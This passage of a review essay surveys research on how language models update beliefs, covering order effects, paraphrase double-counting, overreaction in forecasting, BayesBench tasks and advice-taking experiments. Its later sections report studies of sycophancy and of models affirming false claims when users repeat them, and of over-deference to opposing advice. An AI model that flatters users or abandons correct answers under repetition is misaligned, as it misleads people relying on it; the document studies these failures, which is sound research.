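Coin flips are all alike, so these experiments are weak evidence of how models handle documents and arguments. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. The researchers gave the models equal amounts of evidence for and against the answer they already favoured, then reversed the order. Models generally kept their original answer more often when the supporting documents came first, a primacy effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), four models tested on biological evidence also shifted further in response to a piece of evidence when it came first.

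The coin-flip experiments described earlier found recency instead. Hogarth and Einhorn's model may explain the difference. It predicts primacy when people answer once at the end and recency when they answer after every item. The document tests resemble the first case, and the coin tests, which read off a prediction before each flip, resemble the second. But the tests also used different models and very different kinds of evidence. Giving one model the same evidence in both formats would show whether the timing of the answer is responsible.

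Primacy and recency can also occur together, which puts items in the middle at a disadvantage. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested how well models recalled facts from a list. All of them recalled the earliest facts especially well, and some also did so for the latest. To detect neglect of the middle, an experimenter has to move one item through several positions, as the study of biological evidence did, because reversing the order leaves a middle item in the middle.

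The order of the questions matters too. In an experiment by Vitali and Banaji, GPT-4o's median prior was 95 per cent when they asked for the likelihoods first and 80 per cent when they asked for them last. The order should not affect the prior, because being asked for the likelihoods gives the model no new evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the first witness in the Cab Problem repeats the testimony, the probability of Green should stay at 41 per cent. Someone who counts the statement twice multiplies the prior odds by 16 instead of 4 and gets 74 per cent. Models make a similar mistake with documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, paraphrases of the same evidence often persuaded models about as much as distinct documents did.

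Agreement between independent sources is evidence, and a model can't always tell whether two similar documents share a source. But if it gives paraphrases nearly full weight, anyone can make a weak claim look strong by rewording it a few times.

### Updating over many rounds

How much a new piece of evidence should change a belief can depend on how much evidence came before it. If a coin has come up heads 7 times in 10, one more head raises the observed share from 70 to 73 per cent. After 700 heads in 1,000, one more head barely changes the share. Two reasoners can therefore both put the chance of heads at 70 per cent and rightly respond differently to the next flip. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open-weight models for this difference and found that the largest were no closer than the smallest to the response the evidence warranted.

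When the choice is between two fully specified hypotheses, however, a piece of evidence has the same weight whenever it arrives. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), a model repeatedly played a simple game against an opponent of one of two types. In one example, the first type chose action A 28 per cent of the time and the second type 63 per cent. Each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in the first round or the fifteenth.

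The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B. They asked each model for its belief directly and also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the opponent's type from the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a move. They used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to compare changes in each measure with the correct updates.

In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. The coefficient then fell for both. For internal beliefs, it fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game, and by the third turn of two harder games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the simple game, Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small, a bias called conservatism.

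The prompt was short and contained the complete history, so the models had not run out of context space. Part of the explanation may be that they could access some parts of that history more easily than others. In round 15, a probe could learn to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal state much more easily than the middle moves.

The probe detects information in the model that the model may not use. Its readings could also become noisier in later rounds, which would lower the correlation. Random noise in the measured updates would not reduce their average size, so the smaller updates are better evidence of a real decline than the lower correlation is. The prompts also asked for an answer without written reasoning. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models remained consistent over more than ten data points, so the decline isn't inevitable.

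### When to update, when to hold and what to ignore

A model in a long conversation also has to recognise when nothing relevant has changed. Most evaluations do not test this because they supply all the evidence in one message, as *BayesBench* (2026) points out. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests this by asking the model, after each message, to list every hypothesis the evidence still allows. A program computes the correct list.

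One of the two tasks is to find the fault in an electrical circuit with two resistors. The possible faults are a dead battery, an open switch, and a break or short circuit in either resistor. Current in the main wire rules out a dead battery and an open switch. If no current then flows through the first resistor, either it is broken or the second has shorted. A voltage across the first resistor shows that the first is broken. The other task is a version of Wason's rule-guessing game with a fixed list of rules.

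BeliefTrack measures three kinds of failure:

- **Failed stay:** the model gives a wrong list after new messages that only repeat what the evidence already implied.
- **Failed update:** a message corrects an earlier piece of evidence, and the model does not arrive at the new correct list.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gets the list right, but gets it wrong when the researchers add irrelevant material, such as an appeal to authority or time pressure.

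The table gives the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as percentages.

| | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
| Prompt to track the evidence | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 64 | 81 |
| After training on rules | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| After training on circuits | 31 | 34 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

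These rates come from strict scoring. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if the model failed in any run. They also counted a list as wrong if it missed one hypothesis. If the runs were independent, a rate of 47 per cent would mean a failure in about 19 per cent of single runs. Larger models make fewer errors, but they still make some. In a pilot study of the rules task with irrelevant material, the error rate was 47 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 32 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20 per cent for GPT-5.2.

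The smaller models did worse when there were more messages. They abandoned a correct list more often as the researchers added redundant messages, and failed to revise more often as the gap between a mistake and its correction grew. A tendency to keep earlier answers would explain only the second error, while losing track of the evidence would explain both. A further test supports the latter explanation. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rank the hypotheses, correct ones slipped down the ranking during redundant messages, and those that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom.

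Telling the model to keep track of the evidence and recheck every hypothesis gave mixed results. Training that rewarded correct lists helped much more, reducing failure rates by 71 per cent on average across the models and tasks. The improvement carried over from each task to the other, and the training also made models better at ignoring irrelevant material that it had not included.

### What averaging over orders can repair

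When the pieces of evidence are independent, an obvious remedy for order effects is to ask the same question with the evidence in several orders and average the answers. The averaged answer can never score worse than the average score of the single answers under the logarithmic penalty that Chlon and colleagues use. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, the gain from averaging was about ten times larger for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Llama 3.1 8B.

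Averaging a model's answers over several orders can't remove an error that occurs in all of them. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, each with eight worked examples in 16 orders. The averaged answer was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in all 16 orders. Averaging hardly changed overall accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 32 to 31 percentage points.

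Averaging can also hide a bias by making it uniform. Suppose a reasoner starts at even odds, sees ten items and has a prior coefficient of 0.88, Benjamin's average for people, so later items count for more. Averaging the log-odds over every order removes the order effect by giving each item the same weight, but that weight is 0.6 instead of 1, so the reasoner is still conservative.

The method is also unsuitable when the order carries information. In BeliefTrack, a correction replaces an earlier reading, so shuffling the messages could put the correction before the reading it corrects.

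## Do models move too far on new evidence?

Most of the wrongly sized updates described so far were too small. Imran and colleagues found that every base model they tested moved less than Bayes' rule requires, and Llama's updates shrank as a game went on. Economists have paid more attention to the opposite error, overreaction, because investors and professional forecasters often seem to change their minds too much. They can detect it without knowing the correct posterior, and several groups have now applied their test to language models. (Models can also overreact to laboratory results, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found, and to criticism, but those experiments raise questions of their own.)

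### Errors that a revision predicts

Suppose an economist forecasts that a company's profits will grow by 2 per cent. Good news then justifies a forecast of 5 per cent, but the economist goes up to 6. Over many such cases profits will grow by 5 per cent on average, so the revision is +4 and the average error (the outcome minus the forecast) is −1. A second economist, who goes up only to 4, has a revision of +2 and an average error of +1. An ideal forecaster's errors average zero whatever the revision, because a forecaster who could predict the error would already have corrected it. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko built a regression on this idea:

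forecast error = constant + b × forecast revision

The first economist has a b of −0.25 and the second a b of +0.5. A negative b indicates overreaction and a positive b underreaction. If the earlier forecast was right and the forecasts contain no random noise, a revision is 1 ÷ (1 + b) times the size it should be, so the first economist's revision is a third too large.

One explanation of overreaction is called diagnostic expectations, and it builds on Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge by resemblance. News makes some outcomes more likely than they were, and people give those outcomes too much weight:

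stated forecast = correct forecast + θ × (correct forecast − previous correct forecast)

An ideal forecaster has a θ of 0, and the first economist has a θ of one third. Another explanation is that people overestimate persistence, the share of today's deviation from the average that carries over to tomorrow.

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, compared these explanations. They paid 124 students in Osaka to forecast a series of numbers for 40 rounds, and told them exactly how it worked:

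next value = constant + persistence × current value + random shock

Persistence was 0.6 for half the students and 0 for the rest. Half of each group received a noisy hint about the current value before forecasting it. With hints, b was about −0.3 at both levels of persistence. Without hints, it was −0.38 when persistence was 0.6 and −0.68 when it was 0. The students' forecasts implied that they overestimated persistence. Without hints, they forecast as if it were 0.76 when it was 0.6, and 0.64 when it was 0. Diagnostic expectations cannot explain overreaction when persistence is 0, because news about today's value then doesn't help predict tomorrow's. The researchers concluded that overestimating persistence was the best explanation for most of the students who overreacted.

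However, −0.68 is hard to interpret. With no persistence and no hints, an ideal forecaster never revises, so there is no ideal b to compare it with. Anyone whose earlier and later forecasts vary equally will have a b of about −0.5, whether the forecasts vary by one point or by twenty. The implied persistence is a better measure of the mistake in this case.

### Models on the same task

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a similar task at six levels of persistence from 0 to 1. They copied the task from an earlier experiment in which people overreacted most when persistence was low. The model also overreacted most at low persistence, with a b of −0.46 at a persistence of 0 and −0.26 at 1.

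The first number is close to the −0.5 that equally variable forecasts produce automatically, so it is a poor measure of the size of the overreaction. The second is more informative. At a persistence of 1, the series is always as likely to rise as to fall, so the best forecast is the latest value. If noise was not responsible, a b of −0.26 means that the model's revisions were about a third too large.

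The prompt may have contributed to the overreaction when persistence was low. The researchers asked for the change from the latest value, to imitate how people start from the last point on a graph. When persistence is low, the correct forecast after an unusually high value is a large fall, so a model that predicts only a small change overreacts to the high value. Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference, and a warning about extrapolating recent trends weakened the bias but did not remove it.

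Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed graphs of such series to six models and estimated the persistence their forecasts implied. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, overestimated persistence, as people do.

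The three larger models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. With a persistence of 0.6, only 8 per cent of today's deviation should remain by then, but the models expected more. Telling them the type of process and its persistence made even their one-step forecasts worse. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that the models updated sensibly but did not know how the series behaved. In the original experiment, extra information about the process did not affect people's forecasts.

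*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a related test in a simulated market. A trader passes if its forecast errors are unrelated to how high its forecasts were. Most agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o failed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best.

### Expecting a winning stock to keep winning

Individual stocks that have done well over a few weeks tend to do slightly worse afterwards, but investors often expect the opposite. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested whether GPT-4o makes the same mistake, using 1,283 contests from a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. They gave the model 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without names or dates, so that it could not recall what happened next.

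GPT-4o ranked stocks with strong recent returns highly and gave the latest weeks the most weight. Since returns tended to reverse, its rankings were negatively related to the stocks' later returns. The rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the average human ranking, but people gave more weight to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o gave more weight to recent gains. When asked to forecast the whole market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way.

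The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in cash flow, which suggests that the model was not repeating stock-market folklore. The model also extrapolated from simulated series in which a rise made a fall more likely. The most effective of several prompts reduced the bias by about 30 per cent by having GPT-4o reflect on research about extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions.

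Gao and colleagues' experiment with monthly returns shows how large the effect can be. For each extra percentage point that a stock had gained in the latest month, Qwen3-32B raised its forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After they trained the model on actual stock returns, it lowered its forecast by 0.12 points for each extra point gained.

GPT-4o was also overconfident about the range of possible returns. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked the model for a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing next month's return. The model's ranges contained the return 69 per cent of the time, whereas ranges taken directly from the past returns in the prompt would have contained it 78 per cent of the time.

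### Two pieces of economic news

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, studied how models combine two pieces of news. They started from the Kalman filter, a standard rule that updates a forecast from noisy signals and gives more weight to more reliable ones. Their "Behavioral Kalman Filter" lets the weights differ from the ideal and lets one signal change the effect of the other.

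In 720 trials, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played either a householder forecasting income or a chief executive forecasting profits. Each prompt gave a baseline forecast of 3 per cent growth, followed by reports of a 5 per cent rise or fall in the person's income or the firm's performance and a 5 per cent rise or fall in national output. In the householder role, GPT-4o's average forecast was 7.0 per cent after two good reports and −5.0 per cent after two bad ones. When the reports conflicted, its average forecast was 2.4 per cent if the personal news was good and 1.3 per cent if the national news was good.

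Wang and Liu estimate that GPT-4o gave the baseline a weight of only 0.48, and they take this as a sign that the model discounts its prior. But the baseline was 3 per cent in every trial, so this weight is just the average of the four forecasts, 1.43, divided by 3. The average is below 3 because bad news moved the model's forecasts about twice as far as good news did.

The researchers compare this asymmetry to people's dislike of losses, but it may come from the numbers used in the reports. If the reports are growth rates, −5 is eight points from the baseline and +5 is only two points away, so bad news should move the forecast further. If they are unexpected gains or losses to add to the baseline, a good personal report alone could justify a forecast of 8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, in the role of a chief executive, forecast exactly 8 every time both reports were good. The prompt didn't specify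 which reading was right or how reliable the reports were, so there was no correct forecast to compare with the models' answers and identify an overreaction. The experiment does show that the models gave more weight to news about their own income or firm than to national news.

### A hundred coin flips

The coin task in *BayesBench* has a correct answer. The paper tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin that landed on heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. The flips arrived one per message, and the prompt gave the running totals so the model did not need to count. The model had to predict the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers took the token probability of the letter for heads as the model's belief, and averaged it over two versions with the letters swapped to cancel out any preference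 for one letter.

reference = (1 + heads) ÷ (2 + flips)

The reference is the right answer for someone who starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. It is the share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real flips. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the reference is 76/102, or 74.5 per cent.

All the models generally moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while the larger ones frequently went towards 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair would also stay near 50 per cent at first, but that expectation should make little difference after 100 flips.

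The number of flips per message also affected accuracy, mostly for small models. The average error of Qwen 2.5 3B was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all 100 in a single message, so spreading the flips over several messages did not always increase its error.

### Belief or best guess?

The researchers describe the larger models' extreme answers as over-updating, but training that rewards correct answers could also explain them. Suppose a model correctly believes that a coin has a 75 per cent chance of landing on heads. It will be right 75 per cent of the time if it always predicts heads, but only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if it predicts heads 75 per cent of the time. A model trained this way should therefore give the letter for heads a probability near 1, and that token probability will no longer show the model's belief about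 the coin.

A base model has no such reason to favour the likelier answer, because its training rewards it for predicting how often each continuation occurs. All seven *BayesBench* models had further training to follow instructions, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that such training had made GPT-4's probabilities much less well calibrated. *BayesBench* acknowledges that its questions do not measure a model's internal belief directly. Asking for the coin's bias as a percentage would help separate the two explanations, as would looking at close counts. After 52 heads and 48 tails, a model that gives its best guess should still strongly favour heads, while one that moderately overreacts should stay near 50 per cent.

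The film-rating task gives some support to the best-guess explanation. The prompt describes four types of viewer by their average rating for each of 50 films, with labels in place of titles. The model sees one viewer's ratings, then judges the viewer's type and predicts how many stars the viewer will give another film. The table shows the error in the models' probabilities, measured as the percentage of probability that would have to move to match the correct ones.

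| | Viewer's type | Rating of another film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer but mostly worse at predicting the rating. The researchers conclude that models can identify a person's type but don't reliably use that information. Some models made better predictions when told which type they had judged most likely, which supports this conclusion.

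But the measure also penalises a confident best guess. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. A model that puts 100 per cent on three stars has picked the most likely rating, yet its distance is 60, compared with only 20 for a model that uses no information and gives each rating 20 per cent. The reference calculation also used how widely each type's ratings varied, but the prompt gave the models only the average ratings.

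### Quarrels and symptoms

The other two *BayesBench* tasks have no exact reference posterior. One uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The models either read the facts in stages or received them in conversation with a simulated writer. In conversation they gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault, especially early on, when the facts were ambiguous. The larger models corrected much of this as more facts came in. An apologetic or defensive tone from the writer made no clear difference to the final verdict.

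In the triage task, a simulated patient describes symptoms over several messages, and the model classifies the case as emergency, urgent, observation or routine. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models misjudged between 54 and 95 per cent of the urgent cases, often calling them emergencies. Smaller models tended to move observation cases up to urgent, and larger ones moved them down to routine.

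The researchers compare this to the coin results because the larger models again gave extreme answers. A preference for the most likely answer cannot explain this, because a model that rated "urgent" most likely would have chosen it. Caution could explain why models classified urgent cases as emergencies, but not why the larger ones classified observation cases as routine. These look like real errors of judgment, but there is no correct posterior to compare against at each step, so the models may have misread the symptoms rather than moved too far.

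### Large updates that barely follow the evidence

Poker tests how well a player can infer hidden cards from an opponent's actions. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player games. They compared these beliefs with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and one that also accounted for how the opponent had played.

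The model gave the opponent a 17 per cent chance of holding a very weak hand, when the correct figure was 66 per cent. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, since most poker hands are weak. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Overall, its beliefs were slightly closer to the answer based on the cards alone than to the answer that also took the opponent's play into account.

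The model made huge updates but still failed to learn from its opponent, because most of its movement was unrelated to the evidence. The correlation between its updates and the correct ones was 0.06, so the correct updates account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in the model's updates. Making every update smaller would not have fixed this. The researchers describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, whatever the strength of the evidence.

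### Do models overreact to weak signals?

Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Updates of a fixed size produce an extreme version of this pattern. Someone who moves to 70 per cent after every card overreacts to a card that justifies 55 per cent and underreacts to one that justifies 95 per cent. In the formula for perceived signal strength, this person's exponent would be 0, while the exponent is 0.76 for people and 1 for an ideal reasoner. The poker model resembles this extreme case, except that its updates were too large overall.

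A direct test would be to show models the same cards at all 16 strengths and estimate their exponent, but the evidence so far is less direct. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how likely it was that two events were secretly connected, such as a colleague's flurry of emails and a promotion decision. Every model gave its lowest ratings when the evidence went against a connection and its highest when records directly supported one. But ratings remained high when the evidence was ambiguous, which could mean that the models overreacted to weak signals or that they assumed from the start that such connections were common.

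How researchers measure a model's beliefs can also affect how sensitive it appears to the strength of evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that stated confidence rose when the evidence was more reliable, but that GPT-4o's token probabilities did not properly follow the strength of the evidence. However, according to research summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), stated numbers cluster near the ends of the scale, and reasoning models rarely give values in the middle. When the prior is even and the evidence is weak, the correct answer is close to 50 per cent, so a model that avoids the middle will seem to overreact.

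The starting belief also limits how far a model can move. A model that starts at 90 per cent can rise by only 10 points. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) therefore warns against ranking models by how far their forecasts move towards the truth. It also found that these movements were about four times larger when the background material revealed the outcome.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how models revise their estimates of a patient's risk. Models moved further on stronger evidence, and further on signs that a patient was getting worse than on matched signs of improvement. After adjusting for how far each estimate could still move before reaching the end of the scale, this difference slightly reversed for subtle signs but remained for moderate and strong ones, and was largest for strong ones. The experiment compared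 responses to good and bad news with each other but not with a correct posterior, so the models may have overreacted to strong signs of decline or underreacted to strong signs of recovery.

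## How do models update when the evidence is another person's word?

In the Cab Problem, the evidence is a witness's word, and the problem states how often the witness is right. A language model rarely has such a figure for a user who gives it an opinion. The user may be an expert, may be repeating a rumour, or may want to hear a particular answer. The model has to estimate how reliable the user is to determine how much to revise its belief.

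### How much should disagreement count?

Suppose you are 80 per cent sure of your answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other one. The adviser had a 30 per cent chance of disagreeing with you if you are right, and a 70 per cent chance if you are wrong.

posterior odds = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 mean a probability of 0.63, so you should lose 17 points of confidence but keep your answer. If you had started at 60 per cent, the same disagreement would take you to 39 per cent, and you should switch. With two options, you should switch whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than your confidence. A model that changes its answer when someone disagrees may therefore be updating correctly, and how often it switches isn't enough to show whether it is too easily swayed.

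This calculation assumes, as in the Cab Problem with two clues, that the adviser's mistakes are independent of yours.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from the token probabilities. They then repeated the question in a second prompt, adding an answer from an invented model and a stated accuracy for that model of between 50 and 100 per cent. Because they had invented the other model, they could make its answer agree or disagree with the first one, or leave it out.

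The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers could not run the version with the hidden answer on people, because they would remember what they had said.

Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. When the prompt gave no advice, the model's confidence should have stayed the same. On average it did when the prompt hid the model's first answer, but it rose by about 21 percentage points when the prompt displayed that answer. The model abandoned a displayed answer only when the advice opposed it.

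The table shows the results when the advice opposed the first answer. The confidence error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule would give.

| | Switched, answer hidden (%) | Switched, answer shown (%) | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85 | 39 | −30 | +9 |
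| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 39 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 84 | −31 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 82 | 36 | unavailable | unavailable |

The models gave opposing advice too much weight, but they also held more strongly to their own answer when they could see it. These biases have opposite effects, and in Gemma 3 27B they almost cancelled out, which left its average confidence nearly correct. In GPT-4o, the overreaction to opposing advice was much stronger than the attachment to its own answer.

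### Is the attachment irrational?

The attachment disappeared when the researchers attributed the displayed answer to another model of similar size. Gemma 3 12B then switched 33 per cent of the time when it could see the answer and 31 per cent when it could not. Some attachment might be defensible, because if a model recalls latitudes unreliably, its earlier answer is a second estimate from the same knowledge and deserves some weight. By the same reasoning, the other model's answer should deserve weight too, and probably more, because that model's knowledge would be partly different. The researchers did tell Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have reduced the weight it gave the answer.

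The model also did not simply copy what it saw. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. It changed these wrong answers 75 per cent of the time, but its real answers only 9 per cent of the time.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. The figures for GPT-4o were almost the same. In the example above, changing your confidence 2.6 times as much as you should would take you from 80 per cent down to 37 instead of 63, so you would wrongly switch.

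An average of ratios can be misleading, because dividing by a tiny correct change gives an enormous ratio. The confidence level below which the model usually switched is easier to interpret. With a 70 per cent accurate adviser, an ideal reasoner switches only if its own confidence is below 70 per cent, but Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96 per cent. With a 60 per cent accurate adviser, Gemma's threshold was 92 per cent.

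The switching point was still 77 per cent when the adviser was right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Random variation in the model's answers explains some of these switches, but it should rarely make a model that is 77 per cent confident switch half the time.

The prompt told the model that it could change its answer, which may have encouraged switching. It also said that the adviser had trained on exactly the same data, which suggests that the two would share many mistakes. Shared mistakes make disagreement from a less accurate adviser even weaker evidence, so this detail doesn't justify the overreaction.

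This asymmetry is the opposite of the confirmation bias that Schubert and colleagues found in slot-machine games, where models learned more from results that supported their choices. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, but they did not test this. People misjudge advisers in other ways. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on overconfident advisers and too little on changes in an adviser's confidence that predicted accuracy.

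### The user's opinion and someone else's

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with, or flattery of, a user. A common test adds the user's opinion to a question and measures how far the model's answer moves towards that opinion. Some of that movement may be justified, because the opinion is evidence.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) added a control to separate the two. It gave models a situation and a piece of evidence, then asked for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end. One version contained no opinion, another said that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and the last replaced the name with "I". It also used questions about whether an action was moral and whether people in a particular country would accept it.

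If the user knows no more than the third person, the two opinions are equally good evidence. If a model moves more towards the user's opinion, the extra movement is sycophancy. The table gives the changes in log-odds when the researchers asked each model once for a probability. The last column shows where the extra movement alone would take a belief that started at 50 per cent.

| | Effect of a third person's opinion | Extra effect if it is the user's | 50% would become |
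|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

All six models shifted further towards an opinion when it was the user's than when it was someone else's, but the difference was tiny in the last two. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 towards the user's opinion, and about four fifths of that shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. A test without this control would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

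The control is imperfect. A user who describes a situation may know things the description leaves out, which would justify giving the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's. On the other hand, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting at agreement with it, as Atwell and colleagues point out. Some of the movement towards the third person's opinion could therefore also be sycophancy.

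### Does sycophancy make models less Bayesian?

Atwell and colleagues also calculated a reference posterior from each model's own prior and likelihoods. Even when the prompt contained no user opinion, the models' direct answers differed from it by about 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed the overall error by between −3 and +6 points, so sycophancy accounted for only a small part of the models' inconsistency.

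Moving up towards the user's opinion increased the model's error when its initial answer was already above the reference posterior, and usually reduced the error when the answer was below it. Atwell and colleagues present this as support for one of their hypotheses, but the increase follows from arithmetic, because raising a number that is already too high always moves it further from the target.

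Their reference posterior also accounts for the evidence in the prompt but not the user's opinion, so a model that correctly treated a well-informed user's opinion as evidence could get a worse score. The comparison with a third person avoids this problem, which makes it a better test of sycophancy.

The omission also affects Atwell and colleagues' attempt to train Llama 3.2 1B to give the same answer, consistent with its own prior and likelihoods, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra movement towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the movement towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The trained model mostly stopped distinguishing between the user and other people, but it still moved towards both.

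A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, reduced the total movement from 1.16 to 0.70. When the researchers asked each question five times, this method still reduced the total, but the first method increased it. Neither method taught the model when to give an opinion more weight.

### Repeating a false claim

A speaker who repeats a claim gives no new reason to believe it. Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models by repeating a false statement, such as "a square has five sides", throughout a conversation. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses (Hedrih 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*).

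University of Arizona News' *Study* found that GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The other models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. All of these are old by late 2026, so their vulnerability rates are weak evidence about current models.

When contradicted, all seven models changed their answers more often on obscure topics. This is partly reasonable, because someone who is less sure of a fact should revise their belief more when another person contradicts it. Being less sure would not justify revising it again each time the person repeats the claim.

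Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which is harder to defend than giving in. Giving in may reflect too much trust in the user, but no fixed level of trust would make a belief rise and fall as the same message is repeated. The senior researcher, Marvin Slepian, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision could get either answer by chance.

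A share of responses is also a poor measure of how strongly a model believed the claim. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuadable when prompts became more argumentative, but this was mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that they could not reliably interpret.

Four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. A model that abandoned any answer when challenged could also do well on such a test, so researchers need to challenge correct answers too. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) does this by presenting models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections on knowledge and safety questions.

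### What is a report worth?

In most of these experiments, a model could err by misjudging the speaker or by combining the evidence badly. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) separated these two errors with a version of the bookbag problem.

Suppose the red urn holds 70 per cent red chips and the blue urn holds 30 per cent. A red chip that you see yourself multiplies the odds of the red urn by 2.33. Now another participant draws a chip from the same urn and says it is red, and this participant's reports are true 80 per cent of the time. The report could be a true report of a red chip or a false report of a blue one:

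probability of a red report from the red urn = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

probability of a red report from the blue urn = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The likelihood ratio is 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or 1.63. If the participant were right only half the time, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, and the report would provide no evidence.

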